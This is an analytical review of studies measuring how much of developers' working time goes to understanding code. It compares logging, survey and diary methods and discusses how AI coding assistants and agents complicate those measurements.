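In many of the examples, developers had to work out information that the code's author had but didn't write down. One method read from five files through objects called "br1" to "br5", and developers kept going back to the definitions to see which was which. A class for sending emails had variables such as "userName" and "UserName" because several people with different styles had worked on it, and a developer had to trace each variable to learn what it meant. Another developer spent half an hour looking for a bug in a class of more than 2,000 lines that handled several kinds of stock trading. In 30 of the 200 sessions, the developer added comments to the code they had struggled with.

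These percentages describe what long sessions had in common, but they don't show what made them long, because Xia and colleagues did not examine short sessions for comparison. They note that much of the code they inspected had few or no comments, so developers may have encountered uncommented code just as often in sessions that took five minutes. The examples make it plausible that poor names and missing comments slow developers down, but a manager can't use the table to estimate how much time better comments would save.

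The zero in the last row is the most revealing result for a reviewer of unfamiliar code. Five of the ten interviewees said that not knowing the client's business makes software harder to understand. One said this is very common among people who have just joined a project and first have to read the code and documents to understand the whole project. Yet the researchers did not assign this cause to any session. A replay can show that a method has no comments, but not what the person reading it doesn't know. The researchers may therefore have blamed missing comments when a developer with more background would not have needed any. They had also excluded the newcomer with 96 hours.

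### Other logging studies

No published study appears to have repeated either measurement with the same rules on a new group of professionals. The 2014 forerunner by Minelli and colleagues isn't an independent check, because it shares most of its authors and its assumption about pauses with the later study. The tools used in 2014 did not record typing, so the researchers had to guess how much of the time before each recorded edit the developer had spent editing. Depending on the guess, the estimated share of time spent on comprehension ranged from 54 to 88 per cent for the Smalltalk developers and from 56 to 94 per cent for the students working in Java. When the researchers assumed half, the shares were 71 and 75 per cent. The students were changing a system they had never seen, which might explain their slightly higher share, but they also used a different IDE and recording tool.

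*Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (2023) uses the same pause rule, but with an upper limit of ten minutes instead of five. In its experiment, people who worked with code on a canvas spent less time on understanding and navigation than a control group. The experiment didn't measure what share of developers' ordinary work goes into understanding code.

Astromskis, Bavota and colleagues (2017), in *Patterns of developers behaviour*, recorded about 1,000 hours of work by six professional developers at a company that makes control software for manufacturing and agricultural machines. Their tool logged which window was active and which file or page it showed. In an average session, developers spent 61 per cent of the time on source code files, 16 per cent on utilities such as image-processing programs, 14 per cent on communicating with colleagues, 8 per cent on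 running the system they were developing and 2 per cent on looking for help online.

The 61 per cent covers everything a developer did with a source file, including editing and navigation, because the tool could not tell reading from writing. It is therefore not a comprehension share, although it is close to the 58 per cent that is. It can also include breaks of up to 14 minutes, because Astromskis and colleagues allowed gaps that long within a session. The corresponding total for Xia and colleagues is at most 49 per cent, even if all of their developers' editing and navigation took place in the IDE. The developers at the machinery company therefore seem to have spent more of their time with code than the developers Xia and colleagues studied.

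The difference in browser use is larger, partly because the studies counted different things. Astromskis and colleagues counted only visits to question-and-answer sites and searches that were clearly requests for help, while the 27 per cent from Xia and colleagues also includes email, company websites and testing. But searching for solutions and learning made up half of the pages that Xia and colleagues sampled. If they also took half of the browser time, that would be about 14 per cent of working time, still seven times the share that Astromskis and colleagues found. The kind of software probably matters too. The six developers wrote C++ programs that process sensor data for the company's own devices, whereas each project in the Chinese study included at least one web application.

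Recent writers still cite the 2015 result, sometimes inaccurately. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of IDE logs from developers who use an AI assistant, describes the 70 per cent as including navigation, which Minelli and colleagues counted separately. It also cites a study of Visual Studio by Amann and colleagues, in which developers interacted with the IDE for only 25 per cent of their time. The same percentage of IDE time can therefore be a small part of one developer's work and most of another's. The Pharo study's 70 per cent applies only to the programming sessions that its volunteers chose to record.

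## Which developers and projects show higher or lower shares

The 58 per cent is an average over developers whose shares vary widely. Xia and colleagues found that developers with less professional experience spent a much larger share of their time on comprehension than senior developers. They also found higher shares on projects that had already been released, were written in Java or used many third-party libraries. In their seven projects these features mostly occur together, so the data can't show which of them matters. The study did not measure how well each developer already knew the code, which matters most for a reviewer who has never read it.

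### Experience

| Professional experience | Comprehension share |
|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 66.4% |
| 3 to 5 years | 56.0% |
| Over 5 years | 44.4% |

The strongest pattern in the study is that senior developers spend a lower share of their time on comprehension. According to the published analysis of variance, experience accounts for about 68 per cent of the variation between developers' shares. In separate tests, project phase accounts for about 24 per cent and programming language for about 20 per cent. The difference between experience groups comes mainly from comprehension in the IDE. The groups did not differ significantly in how much comprehension they did in web browsers or document editors.

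All ten interviewees expected senior developers to need less time to understand code, partly because the companies tend to keep people on similar work. One interviewee had worked on five projects, all financial systems. Another, with more than seven years' experience and more than 20 projects, claimed they could predict from a requirements document how the code would be written.

General skill probably helps too. Seven interviewees, all with less than five years' experience, said that layers of abstraction, where classes inherit behaviour from more general classes, made it slow to find their way around code. The three with more experience said they did not have this problem. Xia and colleagues also noticed that some seniors copied code from a web page into the IDE to compare it with their own, while some juniors kept switching between the browser and the IDE.

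However, senior developers' lower comprehension share doesn't necessarily mean they read code faster. Their share is 22 points below that of juniors, so they must spend more of their time on navigation, editing or "other", but the study doesn't show which. If juniors often bring questions to a senior developer, those conversations may count as "other", which would lower the senior's comprehension share even if they read no faster than anyone else.

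When Xia and colleagues sent their results to the ten interviewees, two disagreed with this finding. One expected seniors to spend more time on comprehension because they review code and design architecture, which both require a good understanding of the system. The same interviewee had claimed they could predict the code from the requirements. The two opinions are compatible, since experience can reduce the reading each task needs while bringing more tasks that need reading.

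The logs suggest that the first effect was larger at these two companies, because the seniors' 44 per cent already includes most of the reading they did for reviews at their computers. But the seniors may not have reviewed much. The same interviewee said stricter code review would improve the code and save time on comprehension, and the study doesn't report how much time anyone spent reviewing. So the 44 per cent is weak evidence about senior developers who mainly review changes made by other people or by agents.

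### Released products and new development

Xia and colleagues counted a project as maintenance if its product had been released and as new development if it had not. They report that developers spent 63.22 per cent of their time on comprehension in maintenance projects and 53.54 per cent in new development. They report the same figures for Java (63.22 per cent) and C# (53.54 per cent). The two pairs can't both be right, because the groups contain different people: two of the Java projects were still in development, and one of the C# projects was in maintenance.

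The averages for the seven projects, weighted by the number of participants in each, give a rough check:

| Group | Comprehension, as published | Comprehension, recomputed | In the IDE, as published | In the IDE, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 63.2% | 62.6% | 28.7% | 32.5% |
| New development | 53.5% | 54.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Java | 63.2% | 61.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| C# | 53.5% | 53.9% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

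The recomputed figures are approximate, partly because the participants listed for the seven projects add up to 79 instead of 78.

The repeated pair probably belongs to phase. Xia and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. Their values of 0.97 for language and 1.11 for phase correspond to gaps of about 8.7 and 9.7 points, and the published figures are 9.7 points apart, which matches phase. The IDE figure of 28.72 per cent also appears twice, for Java and for maintenance, and the recomputation fits Java better. None of this changes the direction of the results.

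A project's phase affects what developers read more than how much they read. In the published figures, developers on maintenance projects spent about a third of their working time on comprehension in the IDE, compared with about an eighth for those on new development. The 20 per cent average for IDE comprehension combines the two groups. Comprehension in document editors showed the opposite pattern, taking 5.7 per cent of working time on maintenance projects and 13.7 per cent on new development. One interviewee explained that new development involves more work to understand requirements and less to understand source code.

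Another interviewee blamed staff turnover, saying that sometimes half of a team leaves during maintenance and the newcomers have to learn the code. A third said that maintenance projects have more code to search through. The seven projects don't support the second explanation. The largest, with 11 million lines, was still in development and had the lowest comprehension share of all. The rank correlation between lines of code and comprehension share is zero. (This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.)

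Xia and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a project's age and the share of time its developers spent understanding code, with a rank correlation of 0.09. But this result depends on one project, which was only 14 months old, had already been released and had the highest share. Without it, the correlation would be about 0.7. With only seven projects, neither figure is reliable.

Two of the ten interviewees also disagreed with the finding that comprehension time differs by project phase. One argued that developers read code, search online and reuse libraries in every phase. This objection is stronger if finding code counts as part of understanding it. Developers on new development projects spent more time on navigation, and adding that time to comprehension reduces the recomputed gap between the phases from 8.4 percentage points to 2.3.

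### Language, IDE and libraries

Sorting the projects by both language and phase shows why the two are hard to separate:

| | Maintenance | New development |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 63.6% (28 people, 2 projects) | 56.4% (9 people, 2 projects) |
| C# | 55.8% (4 people, 1 project) | 53.7% (38 people, 2 projects) |

Five-sixths of the participants worked either on Java in maintenance or on C# in new development, so splitting them by language gives mostly the same groups as splitting them by phase. The other two groups, Java in new development and C# in maintenance, have only 13 people in total, and their shares are much closer to those for C# in new development than to those for Java in maintenance. The high shares come from two Java maintenance projects, which may have had something else in common that explains them.

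The developers also used different IDEs, Eclipse for Java and Visual Studio for C#. All ten interviewees thought this was a major reason for the difference, although only six had used both.

Part of the difference may also come from ActivitySpace, which has separate labelling rules for each IDE. For example, it counts activity in Eclipse's Git and History windows as comprehension, but activity in Visual Studio's Team Explorer, which also handles version control, as navigation. It could therefore label the same work, such as looking through a file's history, differently in each IDE. Combining navigation with comprehension reduces the gap between the languages from 7.9 points to 3.7.

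Third-party libraries, or code written outside the project, are another possible cause. One interviewee said Java projects often use many open-source libraries and that developers have to understand what is in them. The four Java projects used 14 to 25 libraries each, and the three C# projects used 2 to 6. Across the seven projects, Xia and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the number of libraries and the comprehension share.

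Some evidence suggests that this is more than a difference between languages. Among both the Java projects and the C# projects, the comprehension share rises with every increase in the number of libraries. But the two Java projects with the most libraries are also the two in maintenance, so project phase could explain much of the pattern.

The number of libraries is correlated with comprehension in the IDE (0.81) but not with comprehension in the browser (-0.31, not statistically significant). This suggests that developers weren't spending the extra time learning about libraries, because they would probably do much of that in a browser, where they can look up documentation and examples. They may have been reading or debugging library code in the IDE, but the study doesn't show this. The experienced developers Levy and Feitelson interviewed were also willing to use a library without studying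 it if it was popular or came from a source they trusted.

The statistical tests make the project comparisons look more certain than they are. The results for language and phase both have p-values below 0.001, but the tests treat every developer as a separate observation. Everyone on a project shares its language, phase and libraries, so the tests are in effect comparing seven projects.

Experience could also explain some of the differences between projects. Juniors' shares were 22 points higher than seniors', so replacing 38 out of every 100 seniors on a team with juniors would raise the team's average by about 8 points, as much as the recomputed gaps for language and phase. Xia and colleagues don't report how experienced each project's participants were, and they didn't test experience together with language or phase.

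The two companies had almost identical averages, 57.5 and 57.7 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that their results would apply elsewhere, but the match is probably a coincidence. All the data from one company came from two projects, which averaged 63.4 and 51.8 per cent, the second-highest and the lowest of the seven.

### Familiarity with the code

Xia and colleagues don't report how long each developer had worked on their project. They excluded two new projects and the newcomer with 96 hours. Excluding the projects probably matters less, since they had little existing code to learn. Other newcomers may well have remained in the sample, given what the interviewees said about turnover. The 58 per cent is therefore an average over people whose knowledge of the code is unknown and probably varied widely.

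Some of the difference between juniors and seniors may come from how familiar they are with the code. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) studied 216 junior developers in Finland, chosen because juniors "most frequently need to approach new code". It didn't measure whether they do, but the project dates in the Chinese study also suggest it. Three of the seven projects, with about half of the participants, were more than four years old. Anyone on them with under three years' professional experience must have joined at least a year after work began, whereas a senior could have been there from the start.

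The interviews also suggest that experience helps less when the work is unfamiliar. The senior who could predict code from a requirements document said that a new kind of project, such as one in Matlab, would still take a lot of time to understand. This interviewee and another senior, who had both led work on rebuilding old systems with little or no documentation, said that developers on such work have to read the code first and spend more than 90 per cent of their time on comprehension. That figure is an estimate from memory about an extreme case, but it is more than twice the average for seniors in the logs. The 200 replayed sessions can't be used to check whether familiarity matters, because a replay doesn't show what a developer already knows.

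*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, compared how long maintainers of an internal code repository and contractors who did not know it took to fix five real issues. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. These times cover the whole task, including writing the fix, and the two groups may have differed in skill as well as familiarity with the code, so the ratio does not measure comprehension alone.

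Learning a whole codebase can take much longer than one task. In *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of novices working in a new codebase, two participants recalled spending months understanding code, and one said it took a year. These are only three recollections, but a two-week recording would mostly miss such a long process.

The figures from Xia and colleagues don't show what share of time developers spend on comprehension when the code is new to them. The juniors' 66 per cent is a poor substitute, because an experienced reviewer has skills that juniors lack, and a junior may have worked on the project for a year or more. An experienced developer in unfamiliar code probably spends more than 44 per cent of the time on comprehension, but the study doesn't show how much more.

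Even an accurate share would understate how much longer it takes to understand unfamiliar code. Suppose a senior developer who knows the code spends 44 minutes of a 100-minute task on comprehension. If a developer new to the code needs five times as long to understand it and the same 56 minutes for everything else, the task takes 276 minutes. The comprehension share rises from 44 to 80 per cent, which is less than double, but the time spent on comprehension rises fivefold, from 44 minutes to 220.

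## Which hours the percentages are a share of

The 58 per cent that Xia and colleagues report for comprehension is a share of about four recorded hours a day. They recorded 78 developers over ten working days and collected 3,148 hours, or about 40 hours each. If each day had eight paid hours, comprehension took about 29 per cent of paid time, and comprehension inside the IDE took about 10 per cent.

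Other studies divide by different totals, such as time in the IDE, active time at the computer, or all the time between the first and last keystroke of the day. Suppose a developer works for eight hours, four of them at the computer. Two of those four hours are in the IDE, including one spent reading code. Reading code is then 50 per cent of the IDE time, 25 per cent of the computer time and 12.5 per cent of the day.

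### From recorded hours to paid hours

Applying the same conversion to all of Xia and colleagues' categories gives this division of an eight-hour day:

| Activity | Share of recorded time | Share of an eight-hour day | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension in the IDE | 20.0% | 10% | 48 |
| Comprehension in web browsers | 27.3% | 14% | 66 |
| Comprehension in document editors | 10.4% | 5% | 25 |
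| Navigation | 24.0% | 12% | 58 |
| Editing | 5.0% | 3% | 12 |
| Other | 13.4% | 7% | 32 |
| Not recorded | – | 50% | 238 |

The eight-hour day is an assumption. With nine paid hours a day, comprehension would take 26 per cent of paid time. If the average developer worked eight-hour days but was absent for one of the ten, comprehension would take 32 per cent of the hours in the other nine.

Some of the unrecorded time probably went into understanding software. ActivitySpace drops gaps of more than an hour, which Xia and colleagues attribute mainly to meals and meetings, and a developer can learn a lot about a system in a long meeting. If developers spent a tenth of the unrecorded time learning this way, comprehension would take 34 per cent of the paid day instead of 29. Shorter meetings stay in the recorded time, probably as part of "other", so the comprehension figure also leaves out any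 learning in them.

Programs that ActivitySpace did not monitor matter much less, because they typically took less than 2 per cent of developers' time. Even if developers used them just for comprehension, including them would raise comprehension's share by only about one percentage point.

### Logs that cover the working day

Four hours at the computer is plausible for a working day. In *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2017) monitored 20 professional developers at four companies in the United States, Canada and Switzerland for a total of 220 workdays. The average day lasted 8.4 hours from the first input to the last, and developers were active at the computer for 4.3 of those hours. But Meyer and colleagues left out every gap of two minutes or more, while Xia and colleagues kept gaps of up to an hour. The developers in China therefore seem to have spent less time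 actively using their computers, unless some of them missed several days.

Meyer and colleagues' software noted the active program and window title every ten seconds. It also asked developers about once an hour what they had been doing, which helped the researchers identify meetings and breaks. They divided the time as follows:

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Reading, editing and navigating code | 21.0% |
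| Email | 14.5% |
| Remote desktop sessions | 12.0% |
| Work-related web browsing | 11.4% |
| Planned and informal meetings | 9.9% |
| Reading and writing documents | 6.6% |
| Unrelated web browsing | 5.9% |
| Planning | 4.8% |
| Debugger, code review and version control | 2.4% |
| Other | 11.4% |

The total leaves out inactive time that the researchers could not explain, so it is somewhat shorter than the whole day. They also couldn't tell what developers were doing in many of the remote desktop sessions, which may have included coding. Even if all of those sessions were counted as coding, work on code would take 33 per cent of the time, and reading is only part of that work.

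Amann, Proksch and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of Visual Studio Usage in Practice*, measured the day from the first recorded event to the last, but logged only what happened in the IDE. Their participants wrote C# for a company that makes tax and accounting software. The logs were anonymous, so the researchers could only say that between 27 and 84 people took part. They analysed 588 days, which lasted eight and a half hours on average:

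| State | Share of the day |
|---|---|
| Another program in use, or away from the IDE | 39.8% |
| Actively using the IDE | 25% |
| IDE open, pause of more than five minutes | 20.2% |
| IDE open, shorter pause | 15% |

The 25 per cent is a little high for a typical day, because Amann and colleagues excluded 293 days with less than half an hour of IDE activity. Including those days would lower the figure to about 20 per cent.

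*Evolving with AI* compares this 25 per cent with Minelli and colleagues' 70 per cent, although the two figures are shares of different totals and cover different categories of activity. Most of the 70 per cent is pauses, while the 25 per cent leaves out all but the shortest pauses.

Amann and colleagues also compared their results with the Pharo study's. Pauses of up to five minutes took 38 per cent of the time in Visual Studio, but 66 per cent of the recorded time in the Pharo study. They suggest that the difference may come from the developers' work settings, IDEs and programming languages. They don't mention a more mechanical cause. Their tool waited 15 seconds after the last event before it started counting a pause, and assigned those 15 seconds to the preceding activity, while Minelli and colleagues waited only one second in the Pharo study.

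An average day had 153 of these short pauses. Adding the first 15 seconds back to each gives another 38 minutes, which raises pauses from 38 to 56 per cent of the time in the IDE. Counting pauses of between one and 15 seconds, which Amann and colleagues left out, would raise the share further. The counting rule therefore explains more than half of the difference between the two studies.

The 61 per cent that Astromskis and colleagues report for source code files can't be converted to a share of the working day. They recorded 1,008 hours from six developers over six months, which is only about 21 eight-hour days per person. Two of the developers worked part-time, the period included summer holidays, and the group often travelled for work, so it isn't clear what share of their paid hours was recorded.

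Their percentages are also averages over 1,038 sessions, so a five-minute session counts as much as a five-hour one. This makes a big difference for online help, which took 2 per cent of the average session but only about a quarter of one per cent of the total recorded time (327 visits averaging 27 seconds, or about two and a half hours). The same calculation raises the share for source code files from 61 to 66 per cent.

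### Diaries, observation and surveys

Before logging tools were common, researchers asked developers to keep diaries or watched them at work. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) describes one such study, by Perry and colleagues, in which 13 developers on a large project recorded every hour for a year which of 13 activities they were doing. Most were in the coding stage, but they reported coding for only about half their time. The activities followed the stages of a project, such as design, coding and testing, so time spent understanding code would have been spread across several of them.

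In the second study, Singer and colleagues (1997) watched eight developers for an hour each and counted how often they switched to each activity. The most frequent was running Unix commands, followed by reading source code. As LaToza and colleagues point out, these counts don't show how long anything took. A developer who runs 20 commands in a minute and then reads one file for 20 minutes has spent nearly all that time reading, but commands would make up most of the count. Meyer and colleagues miss this when they cite the study for the claim that developers spent most of their time reading documentation, but Amann and colleagues also note that it focused on switches instead of durations.

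LaToza and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft directly about understanding. In the 104 survey responses they analysed, developers estimated how they had divided their past week between nine activities. One was "understanding", which meant finding out things about code, such as what a method returns or why someone designed it in a certain way. Editing existing code, writing new code and communicating were separate activities.

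The median times for the nine activities were close together. Nine equal shares would be 11 per cent each, so understanding probably took about a tenth of the typical week, much less than 58 per cent and also less than the converted 29 per cent. However, respondents had to assign each hour to a single activity, and someone who reads code for 50 minutes to make a ten-minute change may remember the hour as editing. LaToza and colleagues expected people to misjudge their time and trusted the answers only to show large differences.

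Their respondents also estimated that 42 per cent of the time they spent understanding code went to reading source code, 20 per cent to using the debugger, and 16 per cent to looking at earlier versions of the code and the comments that came with each change. When the code didn't answer a question, developers usually asked a colleague, and a log would record that conversation as a pause, if at all.

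For *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues (2019) collected 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft about how they had spent their workdays, and concluded that developers spend little time on development. Thomas Zimmermann, one of the researchers, said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that development activities took about half of the day, and that writing code took 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one. But a summary of the paper by DX, a newsletter about developer productivity, describes this 30-minute difference as time spent reading and writing code, so the 66 to 96 minutes, or 14 to 20 per cent of an eight-hour day, probably include reading.

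A more recent survey of Microsoft developers gives no figure for understanding at all. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five workdays, and received 484 complete responses. Communication and meetings took about 12 per cent of the time, coding new features 11, debugging 9, designing systems 6 and code review 5. (These are probably medians. If they were averages, the other 11 activities would have to take slightly more than 5 per cent each for the total to reach 100, yet code review is listed among the activities that took the most time.)

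Time spent reading existing code could fall under debugging, reviewing, refactoring or coding, so a developer could spend half the week on it without any figure in the survey showing this. The responses were collected in June and July 2024, during a company-wide push on security that may have changed how people spent their time. Only 8 per cent of those invited completed the survey.

### Two popular claims

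Programmers often repeat that understanding code takes 70 per cent of their time. One source of this figure is Peter Hallam, who worked on Visual Studio at Microsoft and is quoted in Coding Horror's *When Understanding means Rewriting*. He wrote that developers spend five times as long modifying code as writing new code, and three times as long understanding code as modifying it. For every hour spent writing new code, they would therefore spend five hours modifying code and 15 understanding it, so understanding would take 15 of every 21 hours, or 71 per cent.

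Hallam argues for these ratios by saying, for example, that new code becomes old code almost immediately and that developers have to understand code before they can change it safely. The only evidence he offers is that his team's bug-fixing periods were as long as its periods for new features, which doesn't imply a ratio of five to one. LaToza and colleagues' survey doesn't support the ratios either, since developers at the same company reported spending similar amounts of time writing, editing and understanding code.

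Hallam's figure matches Minelli and colleagues' 70 per cent only by coincidence. His total includes only work on code, and within it developers spend three hours understanding code for every hour they spend modifying it. In Minelli and colleagues' Pharo logs, comprehension took 14 times as long as editing.

Robert Martin's claim, from his book *Clean Code* (2008), is that developers spend well over ten times as long reading code as writing it. He illustrates it with a replay of an editing session, in which the programmer mostly scrolls and moves between files, but he doesn't report a sample or any measured times. The data give very different ratios, depending on what counts as reading and writing:

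| Source | What is compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Minelli and colleagues | Comprehension to editing | 14 to 1 |
| Xia and colleagues | All comprehension to editing | 11 to 1 |
| Xia and colleagues | Comprehension in the IDE to editing | 4 to 1 |
| Ko and colleagues | Reading code to editing code | About 1 to 1 |
| *Global Code Time Report* | Reading, reviewing and browsing documentation in the editor to writing and editing code | 0.8 to 1 |

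The last row comes from a report by Software.com, which collected data from more than 250,000 developers. The median developer spent 52 minutes a day writing or editing code, and the company estimates that developers spent another 41 minutes on other work in the editor.

The two highest ratios exclude pauses to think about the next line from editing time, though most people would count those pauses as writing code. The 11 to 1 ratio also includes time spent on requirements documents and web searches. Counted this way, the ratios seem to support Martin's "ten times more reading", but no study in the table measured that for reading and writing in the ordinary sense.

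### Comparing the studies on the same base

| Study | Base | Method | Category counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minelli and colleagues | Programming sessions | IDE log | Comprehension | 70% |
| Xia and colleagues | Recorded computer time | Log of several programs | Comprehension | 58% |
| Xia and colleagues, converted | Eight-hour day | Calculation | Comprehension | 29% |
| Xia and colleagues, converted | Eight-hour day | Calculation | Comprehension in the IDE | 10% |
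| Amann and colleagues | First to last event of the day | IDE log | Active use of the IDE | 25% |
| Amann and colleagues | Time in the IDE | IDE log | Pauses of up to five minutes | 38% |
| Astromskis and colleagues | Working sessions | Log of active windows | All work in source code files | 61% |
| Meyer and colleagues (2017) | Computer time, reported meetings and breaks | Log and hourly questions | Reading, editing and navigating code | 21% |
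| Meyer and colleagues (2019) | Eight-hour day (assumed) | Survey | Reading and writing code | 14–20% |
| LaToza and colleagues | Past week | Survey | Understanding code | Perhaps a tenth |
| Kumar and colleagues | Past five workdays | Survey | Coding new features | 11% |
| Perry and colleagues | Logged working hours | Diary | Coding | About 50% |
| Singer and colleagues | Switches between activities | Observation | Number of switches | No share of time |

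Some of the disagreements disappear when the percentages are shares of the same hours. Part of the gap between 58 and 70 per cent arises because only Xia and colleagues included pauses of between five minutes and an hour in their total. If their "other" category consists of such pauses, removing it raises their comprehension share from 58 to 67 per cent, although most of that comprehension took place outside the IDE.

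The gap between 58 per cent for comprehension and 21 per cent for all work on code is also smaller than it looks. In the Chinese study, comprehension, navigation and editing together took about 44 per cent of an eight-hour day, including time spent on documents and web pages. The comparable total from Meyer and colleagues' 2017 study, which includes documents, web pages, the debugger, code review and version control, is 41 per cent. The 2017 percentages aren't shares of exactly an eight-hour day, but the two groups of developers seem to have spent similar parts of the day on this work as a whole.

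The time developers spend in the IDE still differs between the two studies. Over all 881 days that Amann and colleagues recorded, including those they excluded from their analysis, developers spent an average of about 2 hours and 20 minutes a day in Visual Studio, not counting long pauses. In the Chinese study, it was at most two hours, and only one if all the navigation took place in other programs. Different kinds of projects could easily explain the difference. Among the projects that Xia and colleagues studied, comprehension in the IDE took from 9 to 37 per cent of recorded time.

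Putting the percentages on a common base also wouldn't show what developers do during pauses. Meyer and colleagues found in 2017 that developers stopped using the computer two or three times an hour, for about four minutes each time. These gaps add up to more than ten minutes an hour. Meyer and colleagues took most of them to be interruptions, such as a colleague's question or a trip to get coffee, but accepted that developers may spend some of them thinking or reading. Under Minelli and colleagues' rules, a four-minute gap in the IDE would count entirely as comprehension.

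## How time is divided when AI writes much of the code

Both main logging studies count a pause at the keyboard as time spent understanding software. This assumption was already debatable in 2015, and it fails when a coding agent does the typing. The developer may be waiting for the agent, reading its changes or looking at a phone, and the log is the same in each case. Researchers can avoid this by having people label recordings of the work. Two studies that did so found that programmers spent 34 per cent of their time in one and 9 per cent in the other checking and correcting what the AI wrote, but the tools they used date from 2022 and early 2025.

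### Why the pause rule fails

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and spends five minutes as shown below. The last column follows the rules Xia and colleagues used.

| What the developer does | Seconds | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Types a prompt in the IDE's chat panel | 30 | Editing |
| Looks at a phone while the agent works | 120 | Comprehension |
| Reads the agent's diff | 60 | Comprehension |
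| Types a correction for the agent | 20 | Editing |
| Reads nearby code while the agent tries again | 70 | Comprehension |

The developer spent 43 per cent of the time on comprehension and wrote no code, but the log would show 83 per cent comprehension and 17 per cent editing.

The comprehension share also depends on how fast the agent is. If the first wait lasted six minutes instead of two, it would exceed the five-minute limit on pauses. The share would then fall to 24 per cent under Xia and colleagues' rules and 72 per cent under Minelli and colleagues', even though the developer had read the same code.

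Where the developer types the prompt can also change how the time is classified. Under Xia and colleagues' rules, time spent prompting an agent that runs in the IDE's console would count as comprehension instead of editing.

Some developers work on something unrelated while the agent runs, and several told METR (2026) that this made it hard to report how long a task had taken. A log would record the reading they did in the meantime, but not which task it was for. If a developer runs three agents at once for an hour, the times for the three tasks could add up to three hours.

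To measure a comprehension share under these conditions, a log would have to record:

- when each agent was running, and on which task
- prompts, separately from code
- when a diff was open, and which of the lines on the screen the agent had written
- where the developer was looking

Without an eye tracker, a log still wouldn't show whether a developer was reading a diff or had just left it open. Even an eye tracker wouldn't show whether the developer understood the change.

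### Checking Copilot's suggestions in 2022

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers from one large organisation to label what they were doing while they coded, including when they paused. Each had about 20 minutes for a small task, such as analysing a dataset or writing a short algorithm, and used the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code whenever they stopped typing. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen, divided into short segments, and chose one of 12 activities for each segment.

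Checking Copilot's suggestions took 22.4 per cent of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14 per cent. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3 per cent, and everything to do with Copilot, including writing prompts and waiting, took 51.5 per cent.

Later writers have confused these totals. *Evolving with AI* cites the study for the claim that developers spend over 50 per cent of their time evaluating and editing AI output, but the study's figure is 34.3 per cent. The difference includes the 4.2 per cent spent waiting for suggestions, and most of the rest is probably time spent on prompts.

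Four of the 12 activities were checking a suggestion, planning new code, waiting for Copilot and not thinking about the code. A keystroke log would record all four as pauses, so the pause rule would not distinguish between them.

The 34.3 per cent may be slightly too low, because each segment could have only one label. If a programmer checked a suggestion and then typed new code in the same segment, the whole segment counted as writing.

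Programmers also often accepted a suggestion first and checked it later. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 3 seconds checking these suggestions before acceptance, and 15 seconds in total once later checking was included. A log that treats acceptance as the end of review would therefore leave out most of the checking time for these suggestions. Programmers later edited about half of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18 per cent of those they checked first.

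These results are limited evidence about understanding an existing system, since most of the tasks involved writing something new. The suggestions were also short, averaging roughly 70 characters, whereas an agent can change many files at once. About half of the participants had never used Copilot before.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR's first trial of AI tools was much more realistic. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, an IDE with a built-in chat and agent, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

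Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent. They were wrong even about the direction of the change, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how AI has changed their use of time.

The researchers also had people with programming experience label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. They excluded recordings with problems such as missing video, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks. In the 44 of these tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4 per cent waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information than developers did without AI, and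 a somewhat larger share idle.

The 9 per cent is much lower than the 34 per cent in the Copilot study, although both figures include reading and correcting the AI's code. One reason may be that Copilot offered suggestions at every pause, while METR's participants chose when to use AI and didn't use it in about one in six of the recorded tasks. Another may be that running tests counted as testing, even when the AI had written the code. The developers also knew their projects well, which probably made the AI's changes quicker to judge.

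The developers do seem to have reviewed the AI's code. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code they used, and all the developers said they had to modify it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's outputs in Cursor, so some of the 9 per cent of their time went on code they then discarded.

The time these developers spent reading is not comparable with the 58 per cent from Xia and colleagues, because the two studies used very different thresholds to separate reading from writing. Becker and colleagues told the labellers that reading and writing are often mixed, and that they should label a stretch as reading existing code only if it lasted more than about 30 seconds. If a developer stops for 12 seconds between two lines of code, the pause is counted as writing in METR's data but as comprehension in Xia and colleagues', where the threshold was one second.

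The recordings may not be typical either. The labellers started with the shorter ones, and many developers didn't record the small changes they made after a colleague reviewed their work.

For a reviewer who has never read the code, 9 per cent is probably too low. Developers in the trial often complained that the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One explained that the model had no information about an odd case of backwards compatibility, in which a particular line had to stay because older software or data still depended on it. This developer could spot the mistake because they already knew about the case. A reviewer new to the code would have to discover it, and might approve the change without noticing the problem.

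### What METR has found since

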